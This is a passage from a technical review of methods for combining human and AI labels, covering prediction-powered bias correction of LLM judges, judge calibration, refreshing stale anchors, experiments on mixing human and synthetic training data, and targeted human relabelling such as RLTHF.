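Search engines often use Precision@4, the share of relevant results among the first four. People label individual results, but Precision@4 is calculated for a whole query, so the basic method doesn't apply directly. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) has the LLM judge estimate the probability that each result is relevant, then uses these probabilities to compute the query's expected score.

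On a public set of shopping searches, 30 human-labelled queries alone gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.50, about the same as labelling 48 queries by hand. The AI judgements cost $946, whereas having people label the 18 extra queries, with four results each, would cost about $180 at $2.50 per judgement. Most of the AI spending was unnecessary, because 3,000 AI-judged queries gave almost the same precision as 60,000. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku cost $79 and reduced the standard error to 3.86. Both models are outdated, and current ones are cheaper.

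Divekar also used the method to rank three versions of a working search system, with 100 human labels, 8,400 AI judgements and two hours of expert time. The AI judgements alone couldn't separate the versions because the judge overrated them all. The corrected scores separated them, and a live test with customers confirmed the order. The winner raised daily sales by about 4%. The live test is useful evidence because its outcome came from outside the labelling process, but a random ranking of three versions would be right one time in six.

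### Comparing groups with 300 to 500 human labels

Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested ways to correct comparisons between groups, such as whether opinion is more common in partisan news than in centrist news. Their data were news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B gave a probability for each class. Wang and Li used either these probabilities or just the most likely class.

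They also compared two corrections. The plain one adds the weighted human-minus-AI difference, as above. The learned one first fits a small model that predicts the human label from the AI's output and the group variables, then corrects that model's predictions. Each item's prediction comes from a model trained without that item's human label, so that overfitting doesn't bias the correction.

The table gives the typical error of the estimated group differences for Qwen3-32B, in percentage points. Errors are measured against the result with human labels for every text. Each figure for a method with human labels summarises 2,000 random draws.

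| Method | News opinion (500 judgements) | Hate speech (300 comments) | Protest type (450 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 12.35 | 5.23 | 5.19 |
| AI labels alone | 12.27 | 3.26 | 3.41 |
| Plain correction, AI labels | 12.40 | 6.25 | 5.40 |
| Plain correction, AI probabilities | 9.82 | 5.62 | 4.53 |
| Learned correction, AI probabilities | 11.30 | 4.78 | 4.30 |

Plain correction with single labels did worse than human labels alone on hate speech and protests for all three models. Plain correction gives the AI full weight, which can add more noise than it removes. Learned correction with probabilities beat human labels alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset, with gains equivalent to having 18% to 61% more human labels.

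AI labels alone had the smallest error in two of the three columns. On those datasets Qwen's bias was small, and correcting it with a few hundred human labels added more random error than the bias it removed. A researcher with only AI labels couldn't have known that the bias was small, and uncorrected probabilities from the same model gave an error of 16.80 on news opinion.

Keeping the probabilities instead of single labels takes no extra human work. It reduced the error of plain correction by 3% to 21% and that of learned correction by 1% to 4%. Wang and Li estimate that, with learned correction, this reduces the number of human labels needed by roughly 6% to 12% on news and protests, and by 0% to 6% on hate speech.

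### Calibrating a judge's scores

A judge's scores are calibrated if, for example, people pass 80% of the answers to which it gives a score of 0.8. Anchors can provide a simple calibration. In the first example, people passed 120 of the 142 anchors that the judge passed (84.5%) and 6 of the 58 that it failed (10.3%). The developer can replace each pass with 0.845 and each fail with 0.103. Averaged over the 10,000 answers, these scores give

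0.70 × 0.845 + 0.30 × 0.103 = 62.3%,

the same as the correction with the best weight.

A score that is calibrated overall may still be wrong for particular groups. The judge might score long answers too high and short ones too low, so that the errors cancel. Multicalibration requires the scores to be calibrated, within a tolerance, in many groups at once. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to preference pairs. The method takes the judge's stated confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ, and uses human preferences to learn where that confidence is too high or too low.

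The researchers tested the method on five datasets with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta. The median reduction in calibration error was about 64% for groups defined by position, 60% for groups defined by length and 46% for groups defined by whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. Accuracy rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average. The errors fell further when the researchers specified which groups to check.

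These gains required many more human labels than the other methods here. The datasets had between 709 and 73,900 human-labelled comparisons, and the method learned from four-fifths of them at a time. At $2.50 per comparison, labelling them all would cost between about $1,800 and $185,000, depending on the dataset. The largest gains came on the largest datasets. On the one with 73,900 comparisons, accuracy rose from 63% to 69%. On the two smallest, simpler methods sometimes did as well or better. The guarantees are also weaker for rare groups. With 200 anchors, a developer can calibrate the overall score and perhaps the scores for two or three large groups.

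A calibrated judge can still be biased on new data, so a developer can also apply the prediction-powered correction after calibration. The anchors used for the correction should be different from the labels used to fit the calibration, unless the developer uses a scheme like Wang and Li's that predicts each item without using that item's label.

### When anchors go stale

Angelopoulos and colleagues' basic method assumes that the anchors and the other items come from the same source, and that the AI labeller was fixed independently of the anchors. If either assumption fails, the formula still produces an estimate and an interval, but both can be wrong. Suppose the developer switches to a stricter judge, which passes 64% of the same 10,000 answers. Subtracting the old 8-point correction gives 56%, with a 95% interval of about 51% to 61%, which would exclude a true rate of 62%.

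What the developer has to renew depends on what changed.

| Change | Are the old human labels still usable? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New judge or judge prompt | Yes | Run the new judge on the old anchors |
| New evaluated model, questions with fixed answers | Yes | Grade its answers to the anchor questions |
| New evaluated model, open-ended answers | No | Have people label a sample of its answers |
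| New users or topics | Only in part | Draw new anchors from current data |
| New labelling instructions for people | No | Relabel the anchors |

Replacing the judge is the cheapest change to handle. Running a new one on 200 anchors costs about $2 at the price estimated earlier for Claude Opus 5.5. Even a small change to the prompt justifies rerunning the judge on the anchors, because judges are sensitive to wording. But a developer who keeps rewording the prompt until the judge agrees with the anchors has fitted the judge to them, so the measured bias will probably be too small. Tuning the prompt on a separate set of anchors avoids this.

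Correcting scores for new models costs more. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge's bias can differ widely between the models it grades, so the developer must estimate it separately for each one. For open-ended answers, comparing ten models with 200 anchors each takes 2,000 human labels, or $5,000. Reusing one model's correction for the others would be risky, particularly for a new model that is better than the judge.

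Gradual change in the data is harder to notice. Divekar lists it as a limitation of the ranking method, because queries may drift away from the ones that people labelled. A small check won't reliably detect this drift. In the first example, the bias estimated from 50 new anchors would have a standard error of about 5 points. The developer could distinguish it from the old estimate only if the two differed by more than about 11 points, which is larger than the original bias. With 200 new anchors, the difference would still have to be about 7 points. Replacing anchors on a schedule is safer than waiting for a check to show that they are out of date. Replacing the oldest 50 of 200 each month would cost $125 a month and keep every anchor less than about four months old, though the correction would still lag behind a sudden change.

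## Experiments on the share of human labels in training data

A developer can subtract an AI judge's bias from a pass rate, but a model trained on AI labels learns their errors. Researchers train copies of one model on different mixtures of human and AI labels and compare them on the same test set to find out how much human data such a model needs. In some experiments about a hundred human examples made a large difference, while in others the models did better on AI labels alone.

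### Replacing human examples step by step

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, kept the size of the training set fixed and replaced a growing share of its human examples with synthetic ones. They used eight datasets, four for judging whether a text supports a claim and four for answering questions about a text. For each synthetic example, GPT-3.5 Turbo received three human examples and a new text, then wrote either a claim to fit a given label or a question and its answer. The experiment therefore tested AI-written examples, not just AI labels on real items.

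The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each mixture. On almost all datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples cost little, and replacing the last 10% cost much more. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the score was 47.9 with only human examples, 44.5 with 10% human examples and 18.2 with none. (The score, called BLEU, measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer, out of 100.)

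They then looked more closely at the end of the curve, using training sets of 5,000 examples. The table gives the average BLEU score over three runs on the question-answering datasets.

| Dataset | 250 human examples | 125 human examples | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 30.3 | 38.4 | 19.1 |
| FairyTaleQA | 38.8 | 36.9 | 28.4 |
| QAConv | 37.2 | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| ROPES | 68.7 | 69.5 | 59.6 |

Adding 125 human examples raised the score in every run on all four datasets. Doubling that to 250 made no consistent difference. The score dropped on CoQA, but probably by chance, since single runs with 125 human examples scored from 30 to 43.

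The human examples may have helped mainly by showing the model what an answer should look like. GPT-3.5's answers tended to be longer than people's. Removing the last 10% of human examples from the CoQA data lowered exact matches with the reference answers from 36% to 14%. But one of two looser measures, which count a match if one text contains the other, stayed at 58.2%.

Human data also did better in tests on unfamiliar data. Ashok and May trained models on two fact-checking datasets and tested them on a third. As the synthetic share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, accuracy on one test set fell steadily from 83.0% to 80.6%, 79.2%, 78.9% and 76.0%. The last few human examples had no special value in this test. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the researchers saw the original pattern with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet too. A current model might well imitate the human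 examples more closely.

### The break-even price

Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples it takes to replace 200 human ones. They trained models on x synthetic examples and fitted the curve

y = a₀ + a₁ log x

to the scores. They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set, measured the new score y*, and solved for the number of synthetic examples that would have matched it, exp((y* − a₀)/a₁).

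On WANLI, a fact-checking dataset, 200 human examples were worth 17,671 additional synthetic ones on average. If a human example costs h and a synthetic one costs s, the human examples are the cheaper way to get the same gain when

200h < 17,671s, or h/s < 88.

Human data is therefore better value than synthetic data as long as a human example costs less than about 88 times as much as a synthetic one. The paper's text appears to state this backwards, with a synthetic example costing more than 73 times as much as a human one.

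| Dataset | Synthetic examples worth 200 human ones, mean | Median | Break-even price ratio, from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 17,671 | 16,905 | 85 |
| ROPES | 17,333 | 6,006 | 30 |
| FairyTaleQA | 281,951 | 36,901 | 185 |
| FEVER | 1,155 | 237 | 1.2 |

A generalist's label now costs about 275 times as much as one from Claude Opus 5.5, as the first section estimated. At that price ratio, synthetic data would be the better buy on all four datasets by the median, and on all but FairyTaleQA by the mean. The break-even ratios are very rough because the curve is logarithmic, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the number of examples. Ashok and May advise against taking the numbers literally. There would be no break-even price if, as they suggest may sometimes happen, human data reaches a score that no amount of synthetic data would.

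The WANLI figure also measures something narrower than it seems to. GPT-3 drafted that dataset's "human" examples, and people then revised and labelled them.

### When AI labels trained better models

A developer who already has real items needs only labels for them. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) compared human and AI labels on German TikTok comments about immigration. The labeller answered two yes/no questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment was classed as anti-immigrant if both answers were yes.

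Crowd workers labelled 3,800 comments for training, and GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labelled the whole pool of about 25,000. The researchers used each set of labels to train four small language models and tested the models on other comments that several people had labelled. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

| Training labels | Cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
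|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $29 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| 24,774 from Qwen3.5 | own hardware | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

Three of the four models performed better with the full set of GPT-5.2 labels than with the human set, and the GPT-5.2 labels cost less than a tenth as much. The human labels cost only about 8 cents each. At the $2.50 estimated earlier for a generalist's preference label, the human set would have cost $9,500.

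Each human training label came from one crowd worker, whereas the test labels were majority votes, which may explain how AI labels could win on a test set labelled by people. The workers often disagreed, with agreement between 0.43 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so many of the human training labels would have differed from a majority vote on the same comment. The AI labels weren't especially accurate either. People confirmed the label on only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 had marked as anti-immigrant.

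Task wording also affected the scores. When GPT-5.2 was asked one question instead of two, its 3,800 labels produced scores 0.018 to 0.050 lower. The researchers had originally split the question for the human labellers, whose agreement was only 0.175 in a pilot with one question.

The models trained on AI labels were more often confident when they were wrong. With human labels, 2% to 14% of a model's mistakes had a confidence above 90%, compared with 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. If a platform sent moderators only the decisions below 90% confidence, they would see none of these mistakes. The AI labels also had a weakness that doesn't show in the overall scores. GPT-5.2 marked comments about border control as anti-immigrant more often than people did, by 49 percentage points.

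The study has two limitations. The researchers used GPT-5.2's answers to the single question to choose which comments people would label, so the test set isn't fully independent of the AI. They also didn't train a model on both kinds of label, so nobody knows whether the 3,800 human labels would have improved the set of 24,774.

### When human labels trained better models

*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. The task was to decide whether a tweet described a specific computer-security threat. People labelled 1,497 training tweets and Llama 3.3 70B labelled 11,451. The table gives F1 in percent.

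| Training labels | CTI-BERT | CySecBERT | SecRoBERTa | SecureBERT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,497 human | 95.4 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 94.7 |
| 11,451 AI | 93.1 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 92.6 |
| Both | 93.2 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 94.5 |

Models trained on human labels scored about 3 points higher than models trained on the same number of AI labels. Using nearly eight times as many AI labels did not close the gap.

The human labels were much better here than in the TikTok study. Two security specialists labelled every tweet, and their agreement was 0.89 on a similar scale. The researchers discarded the 103 tweets on which the specialists disagreed, so the test set contained none of them. The remaining labels would have been hard for any AI labeller to beat.

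The AI labeller's mistakes were probably systematic. Llama agreed with people on about 90% of a sample of these tweets. As a rough rule, if a share e of labels is wrong at random, n labels carry as much information as n(1 − 2e)² correct ones. With e = 0.1, the 11,451 AI labels would be worth about 7,300 correct ones, nearly five times the size of the human set. But all four models did worse with the AI labels than with the human ones, as would be expected if the mistakes were consistent and didn't average out.

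*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) compared human and AI labels, with inconclusive results. It trained a system to match items to accounting regulations, using either 1,616 human-labelled pairs or 4,930 pairs on which several AI labellers agreed. Human labels did slightly better on regulations that had appeared in training, and AI labels did better on new ones, but the confidence intervals overlapped and there were only 25 new regulations.

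### Spending the same money on preference data

Comparing equal numbers of human and AI examples can mislead a developer on a budget, because AI data is so much cheaper. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares equal spending instead. It prices a human preference example at $1.30, based on what an earlier study paid crowd workers, and a synthetic one at about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarisation. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic conversations.

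As in Ashok and May's work, AI produced the synthetic examples in full. A small Llama model generated the conversations, and Qwen3 32B chose the better of two answers. The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured each model's win rate, which is how often an AI judge preferred its answer to a reference answer.

At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as any human source, and most of the gain came from the first few hundred dollars. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, or 10,000 examples. At that budget, it beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it remained behind on summarisation for all three.

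Training on a small human set alone could even do harm. Qwen 2.5 7B had a summarisation win rate of 41% before training and 21% or less after training on 230 or 307 human examples. It took about 6,000 examples, costing $7,800, to regain its original win rate. This is compatible with the benefit Ashok and May found from 125 human examples, because those were combined with 4,875 synthetic ones.

The source of the human data also made a large difference. Training on one dataset of preferences inferred from Reddit comment scores made all three models worse. Banerjee and colleagues got much better results with data from annotators who had compared chatbot answers under explicit guidelines.

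Adding synthetic data did not always help. The helpfulness win rate of one model, Olmo 3 7B, fell from 88% to 79% when the synthetic budget reached $1,000. All the synthetic conversations came from a single small model, so additional ones may have taught Olmo little. Lambert associates failures of synthetic training mainly with repetitive, unfiltered output from one model, and writes that varied sources and strong filters largely prevent them. A stronger generator might therefore allow higher win rates.

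### Mixing both kinds of label

Simply pooling human and AI labels has usually failed to combine the accuracy of human labels with the volume of AI ones. In the test by Lee and colleagues, human raters preferred summaries from a model trained on both human and AI preferences over the baseline's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a model trained on human preferences alone. The difference was not statistically significant. On the security tweets, adding AI labels to the human ones lowered the score by 1.5 to 2.3 points for two models and barely changed it for the other two.

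One reason is that AI examples can easily outnumber human ones. Banerjee and colleagues tried $13,000 mixtures in which they spent 95% to 99% of the money on human data. Even at 99%, the remaining $130 bought about 12,700 synthetic helpfulness examples, more than the 9,900 human ones. On summarisation, Llama 3.1 8B had a win rate of 52% to 56% with the mixtures, 59% with human data alone and 72% with the best synthetic set.

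A developer can instead give some examples more weight than others. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 45,000 human preferences, 110,000 preferences from Gemini 3 Flash, or both. The prompts and answers came from one collection of real chatbot comparisons, so the experiment isolated the effect of the labels. When every example counted equally, human preferences alone gave the best result, followed by the mixture and then AI preferences alone.

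The researchers then learned a weight w for each example from a smaller set of trusted preferences. The reward model minimises the weighted loss

w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ,

where ℓ is the model's loss on one preference pair. After a stretch of training, the method calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected the loss on the trusted set. It raises the weights that would have reduced this loss, lowers those that would have increased it, and repeats the process. With these weights, the mixture beat either source alone.

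This is good evidence that AI labels can add something to a large human set, but it took thousands of trusted preferences as well as the 45,000. Fewer may be enough. In a separate test on science, mathematics and coding, Driss and colleagues used 250 trusted pairs to learn the weights and added the rest to the training data. This worked better than training on all the trusted pairs, at every budget they tried. But weights can't supply correct examples that are missing from the data, as with the sarcastic threats discussed earlier.

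A simpler option is to train on the AI labels first and the human ones last. *khammoon* (2026) used this order for a program that splits Thai words into meaningful parts. After fine-tuning on human labels, its F1 was between 99.70% and 99.74%, whatever the quality of the earlier AI labels. How a developer mixes in AI labels matters less when those labels are more accurate. When they made up half of the fine-tuning data, F1 fell by 0.43 points with uncorrected labels but only 0.02 points after two rounds of correction.

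### How the best mixture depends on the budget

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) used the same order, weak labels and then good ones, to study how a developer should divide a budget. The researchers assumed that a good label costs 1 unit and a weak one 0.1, and they trained Llama 3 8B on binary classification tasks. The table gives the best result at each budget. The label counts are approximate because they are calculated from these prices and the rounded shares reported in the paper.

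| Budget | Accuracy | Weak labels | Good labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 170 | 0 |
| 65 | 70% | 650 | 0 |
| 257 | 77% | 1,220 | 135 |
| 1,025 | 82% | 420 | 980 |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0 | 4,097 |

With a very small budget, the developer can't buy enough good labels to teach the model the task, so weak labels are a better use of the money. Once the model has learned most of what it can from weak labels, more of them add little, and good labels help more. With a large budget, good labels alone are enough.

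Real AI labels cost far less than a tenth as much as human labels, but Mallen and Belrose found that the price of weak labels didn't change the overall pattern much. Label quality and model size mattered more. Mixing weak and good labels helped less when the weak labels were more accurate, because weak labels alone did well. Larger models needed fewer good labels, and ten were enough for GPT-4o mini to reach 92% accuracy on the MMLU exam questions.

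The weak labels came from a small model trained on 8,000 correct labels. Its mistakes probably differ from those of a current AI labeller, so the budgets at which one strategy overtakes another will differ too.

### Whose labels form the test set

A test set labelled by people can favour a model trained on human labels, especially if the same people labelled the training and test data under the same instructions. In Lee and colleagues' experiment on harmless dialogue, the reward model trained on human labels matched 72.1% of held-out human preferences, and the one trained on AI labels matched 69.7%. Yet human raters judged more of the replies harmless when the chatbot was trained on AI labels (see the first section), so a developer who looked only at the held-out preferences would have picked the less harmless chatbot.

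An AI judge may have the opposite effect, by rewarding whatever the AI labeller preferred. Banerjee and colleagues' judge agreed with each of two people on 66% to 78% of a small sample, about as often as the two agreed with each other. This agreement is reassuring about the judge's average quality, but the judge and the labeller could still share a bias towards AI-written answers, which could account for part of synthetic data's lead.

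The TikTok result is harder to dismiss, because people labelled the test set and three of the four models still did better when trained on AI labels. Hakimi and colleagues spent about $100 of their $416 human labelling budget on the 1,200 comments they kept for development and testing. Without those labels, they couldn't have known that the $29 AI-labelled training set was better than the $316 human-labelled one, or that it failed on comments about border control.

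## Experiments on sending hard cases to people

According to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), the dominant way to choose which items people label is to have a language model label everything, give each label a confidence score, and send the least confident ones to people. How much this helps depends on how well developers can predict the AI labeller's mistakes and whether people can determine the right labels for those items.

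### How to find hard cases

Many of the methods come from active learning, in which a model helps choose its own training data. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The developer trains a model on a few labelled items, uses it to pick the unlabelled items that should improve it most, pays for labels on those, and retrains. This repeats until the budget runs out or the model stops improving.

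The simplest rules use the probability the model gives each class. Least-confidence sampling picks the items whose most likely class has the lowest probability. Margin sampling picks those with the smallest gap between the two most likely classes. Entropy sampling picks those with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, which is largest when the probability is spread evenly across the classes.

These rules can pick different items. Suppose a model gives one message probabilities of 50% for harassment, 49% for violence and 1% for harmless, and gives another 40%, 30% and 30%. Margin sampling picks the first message, because the gap between its top two probabilities is 1 point and the other's is 10. Least-confidence and entropy sampling pick the second. With only two classes, all three rules put items in the same order. Diversity rules pick items unlike those people have already labelled, so that the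 budget isn't spent on fifty near-copies of one message.

Some commercial language models don't provide class probabilities, so developers often ask the model how confident it is. In *CoAnnotating*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) found GPT-3.5's answers to this question unreliable. On a set of news articles, 94.3% of the labels had a stated confidence between 0.8 and 1, so the scores barely separated good labels from bad ones. On a set of sentence pairs that might be paraphrases, labels with higher confidence matched the human labels less often.

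Asking the same question in several ways worked better. The researchers used seven kinds of prompt, including a multiple-choice question and a leading one ("I think these are paraphrases. Do you agree?"), and calculated the entropy of the answers. If six of the seven answers agree, the entropy is 0.41, and if only four agree, it is 0.68. Labels with lower entropy were more accurate on all six datasets. Classifiers trained on the resulting mixtures of human and AI labels scored up to 21% higher than with a random split of the work. GPT-3.5 is out of date, and a current model may estimate its own confidence better, but a developer can check this on a few hundred labelled items.

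A developer can also compare labels from different models. *Double Triangle Annotation* shows people two conflicting AI labels for an item, which makes it harder to simply accept a model's suggestion. *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals, sending people the items with the lowest model confidence and the most disagreement between labelling rules. *ACT as Human* (2025) uses a second model as a critic to estimate the probability that each label is wrong, and people review a sample drawn using those probabilities.

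The remaining method is to train a model on the AI labels and look for labels that differ from its predictions. A model trained on thousands of labels learns the patterns that most of them follow, so this finds occasional errors. It misses mistakes that the AI labeller makes consistently, because the model learns those too.

### How RLTHF works

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), applied this last idea to preference pairs from two public datasets. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs of chatbot replies, compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR has 93,000 training pairs of summaries of Reddit posts.

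GPT-4o labels the pairs first. The researchers then take a random quarter of the dataset, train a reward model on GPT-4o's labels for it, and calculate a margin for each pair:

Δ = r(answer that GPT-4o preferred) − r(answer that GPT-4o rejected).

A large positive margin means that the reward model scores the answer labelled better much higher than the rejected one. A margin near zero means that the two scores are close, and a negative margin means that the rejected answer scores higher. Plotting the margins from highest to lowest gives a curve with two bends, which the researchers use to decide how to treat each pair.

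| Position in the ranking | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Above the upper bend | Keep the AI label |
| Between the bends | Keep the higher-ranked pairs and leave the rest out of the next training set |
| Below the lower bend | Send a batch to people |
| At the very bottom | Reverse the AI label without asking anyone |

The margin at the upper bend determines where automatic reversals begin. If that margin is +3, the method reverses labels with margins below −3, and people start labelling from −3 upwards. The reasoning is that a label the reward model contradicts this strongly is very probably wrong, so a human check would be wasted.

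In each round, people label 4% of the quarter, which is 1% of the whole dataset. The researchers then train a new reward model on the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and the AI labels that ranked high enough. They leave out many doubtful AI labels in the early rounds and fewer later, once the labels are cleaner. The new model ranks every pair again, including those left out of training, and people label from the new bottom of the ranking. After the last round, the reward model labels the whole dataset.

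The researchers measured how often the reward model picked the preferred answer in pairs it had not seen. On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% once human labels covered 6% of the dataset. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% once they covered 7%. A new reward model trained on the fully relabelled datasets reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

At the earlier estimate of $2.50 per generalist label, labelling 6% of HH-RLHF would cost about $24,000, compared with about $400,000 for all of it. But the human share of the training data was higher than 6%, because the reward model learned from only a quarter of the dataset, and by the end human labels covered about 24% of that quarter.

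The researchers also trained small chatbots on the labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a chatbot to fit preference pairs without a separate reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each chatbot's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained chatbot won.

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
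|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7 | 60.2 |

RLTHF beat the fully human-labelled set by 2.4 and 2.1 points on the two datasets. With 4,000 test prompts per dataset, each gap is about twice its standard error, which doesn't include variation between training runs.

### How much of the gain came from choosing the pairs

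Nobody labelled anything new for these experiments. The "human" labels came from the existing datasets, and the researchers revealed them when the method selected examples for human labelling. They had first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label it contradicted, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. All the experiments used the resulting labels as the reference.

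The researchers reversed labels on the grounds that the originals contain many mistakes, and they have some evidence that this helped. A chatbot trained on the altered HH-RLHF labels won 55.7% of its comparisons, against 51.0% with the original labels. On TL;DR the figures were 60.2% and 59.4%. But the reversals probably made the test easier than a real project, because they removed the labels that are hardest for a reward model to fit, and RLTHF relies on a reward model to learn what people prefer. On a quarter of the HH-RLHF pairs, the original human label favoured the answer that the experiment treated as worse.

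A further test shows how much depended on how the researchers used the human labels. They started from labels by GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, and ran five rounds with and without human labels, and with and without repeating human labels and removing doubtful AI ones. The table gives the reward model's accuracy in percent.

| Condition | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels, before any rounds | 75.0 | 74.7 |
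| Five rounds without human labels | 75.7 | 75.2 |
| Five rounds with targeted human labels, no repetition or removal | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| Five rounds with targeted human labels, repetition and removal | 87.7 | 83.7 |

By the fifth round, human labels covered 20% of the pairs in the quarter. Without repetition and removal, they raised HH-RLHF accuracy by only 0.8 points, almost the same as five rounds with no human labels. That gain may be noise, since accuracy without human labels ranged from 73.5% to 75.7% between rounds.

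Repeating human-labelled pairs raises their share of the training set. When human labels cover 20% of the pairs and each appears four times, they supply as many examples as 80% of the pairs would without repetition. AI labels cover at most the other 80% of the pairs, so at least half of the training examples carry human labels. After one more round, human labels are a clear majority.

This complicates the comparison with random selection. For the random baseline, which they call a "strawman", the researchers mixed the same number of randomly chosen human labels into GPT-4o's labels. They don't describe any repetition or removal for it. With 6% human labels on HH-RLHF, RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as the baseline did. (On TL;DR the ratio was 5.3.) Since RLTHF gained 14.9 points, the random labels must have added about 0.9. Targeted labels without repetition and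 removal added 0.8, although that test used a different AI labeller and slightly fewer human labels.

Measuring how much the choice of pairs contributes to RLTHF's advantage would require an experiment with randomly chosen human labels and the same repetition, removal and rounds. That experiment is missing, though it would take only computing time because the labels already exist. Without it, the choice of pairs could account for most of the advantage or very little of it. One result suggests that the choice matters to some extent. Spreading the human labels over several rounds, with a new ranking each time, gave up to 4.2 points more than collecting them all after the first ranking. But extra rounds also give the method more chances to remove bad AI labels, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

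### Errors that never reach a person

Sending hard cases to people can't correct a confident error, because nothing marks it as hard. Suppose GPT-4o tends to choose the longer of two similar answers, while people prefer the shorter one. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels will learn to score longer answers higher. The wrong labels will then get high margins, and RLTHF will keep them in every round. If GPT-4o happened to choose the shorter answer in one pair, the reward model would still score the longer one higher. RLTHF might then send the pair to a person, or it might automatically reverse the label and make one of the few correct labels wrong.

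As a safeguard against the worst cases, RLTHF has people check a few high-margin pairs before the first round to make sure that the AI labeller has broadly understood the task. They check less than 0.1% of the pairs, or about 40 in a quarter of HH-RLHF. Even if all 40 labels were right, the developer could rule out only error rates above about 7% among the high-margin pairs.

Small checks of this kind can look more reassuring than they are. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) used a language model to help create reference answers for data taken from clinical trial documents. Experts reviewed the 40 answers with the lowest confidence and confirmed 35. They also confirmed all 24 answers picked at random from the rest. The paper concludes that the reference answers are about as accurate as fully manual ones. But 24 confirmed answers are compatible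 with an error rate of up to about 12% among the confident answers. The results also don't firmly establish that the low-confidence answers were worse. If all 64 answers had been equally likely to be wrong, there would still have been about a 9% chance of all five errors falling among the 40 low-confidence ones.

The problem can get worse when a model trained on AI labels takes over the work. In the TikTok study described earlier, such models were more often confident when they were wrong.

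A developer can protect against this by spending part of the budget on random items. Baumann and colleagues tested a sampling rule that selects texts in proportion to their predicted chance of error, mixed with 10% uniform sampling. Every text therefore has some chance of selection, so the weighting methods described earlier still apply.

With a budget of 500 human labels, a 10% random share would check 50 of the confident AI labels. If 6% of the confident labels were wrong, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one error. If 2% were wrong, the chance would be 64%. The random share can warn of a large problem, but it is too small to show that the confident labels are good. PAC labelling, which sets its threshold from an audit sample, needs more human labels but can limit the remaining error rate.

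### Hard items that are ambiguous or unlearnable

Some items are hard because no label for them will help. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues studied this in *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), using visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs. Active learning had greatly reduced the number of labels needed for simpler tasks, such as sorting articles by topic. They tested a range of active learning methods with five models on four datasets. None consistently did better than random selection, and some did worse.

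To find out why, they measured a model's average confidence in the correct answer to each training example over the course of training, and how much that confidence varied. On VQA-2, a dataset of about 400,000 questions, confidence stayed low for 25% to 30% of the examples, so the model hadn't learned the right answers despite repeated training on them.

The researchers examined 100 of these examples from VQA-2 and 100 from another dataset, GQA, and all of them belonged to a few recognisable groups. Some VQA-2 questions required reading text in the image, such as "What is the first word on the black car?" Others required outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a blanket. Some GQA questions required several steps of reasoning, and others had more than one right answer, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects.

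Active learning methods selected these examples early and in large numbers. Methods based on low confidence select them because the model's confidence on them stays low, and methods based on diversity select them because they differ from what the model has learned. Random selection picked them only as often as they occurred in the data, so it collected more examples that the model could learn from.

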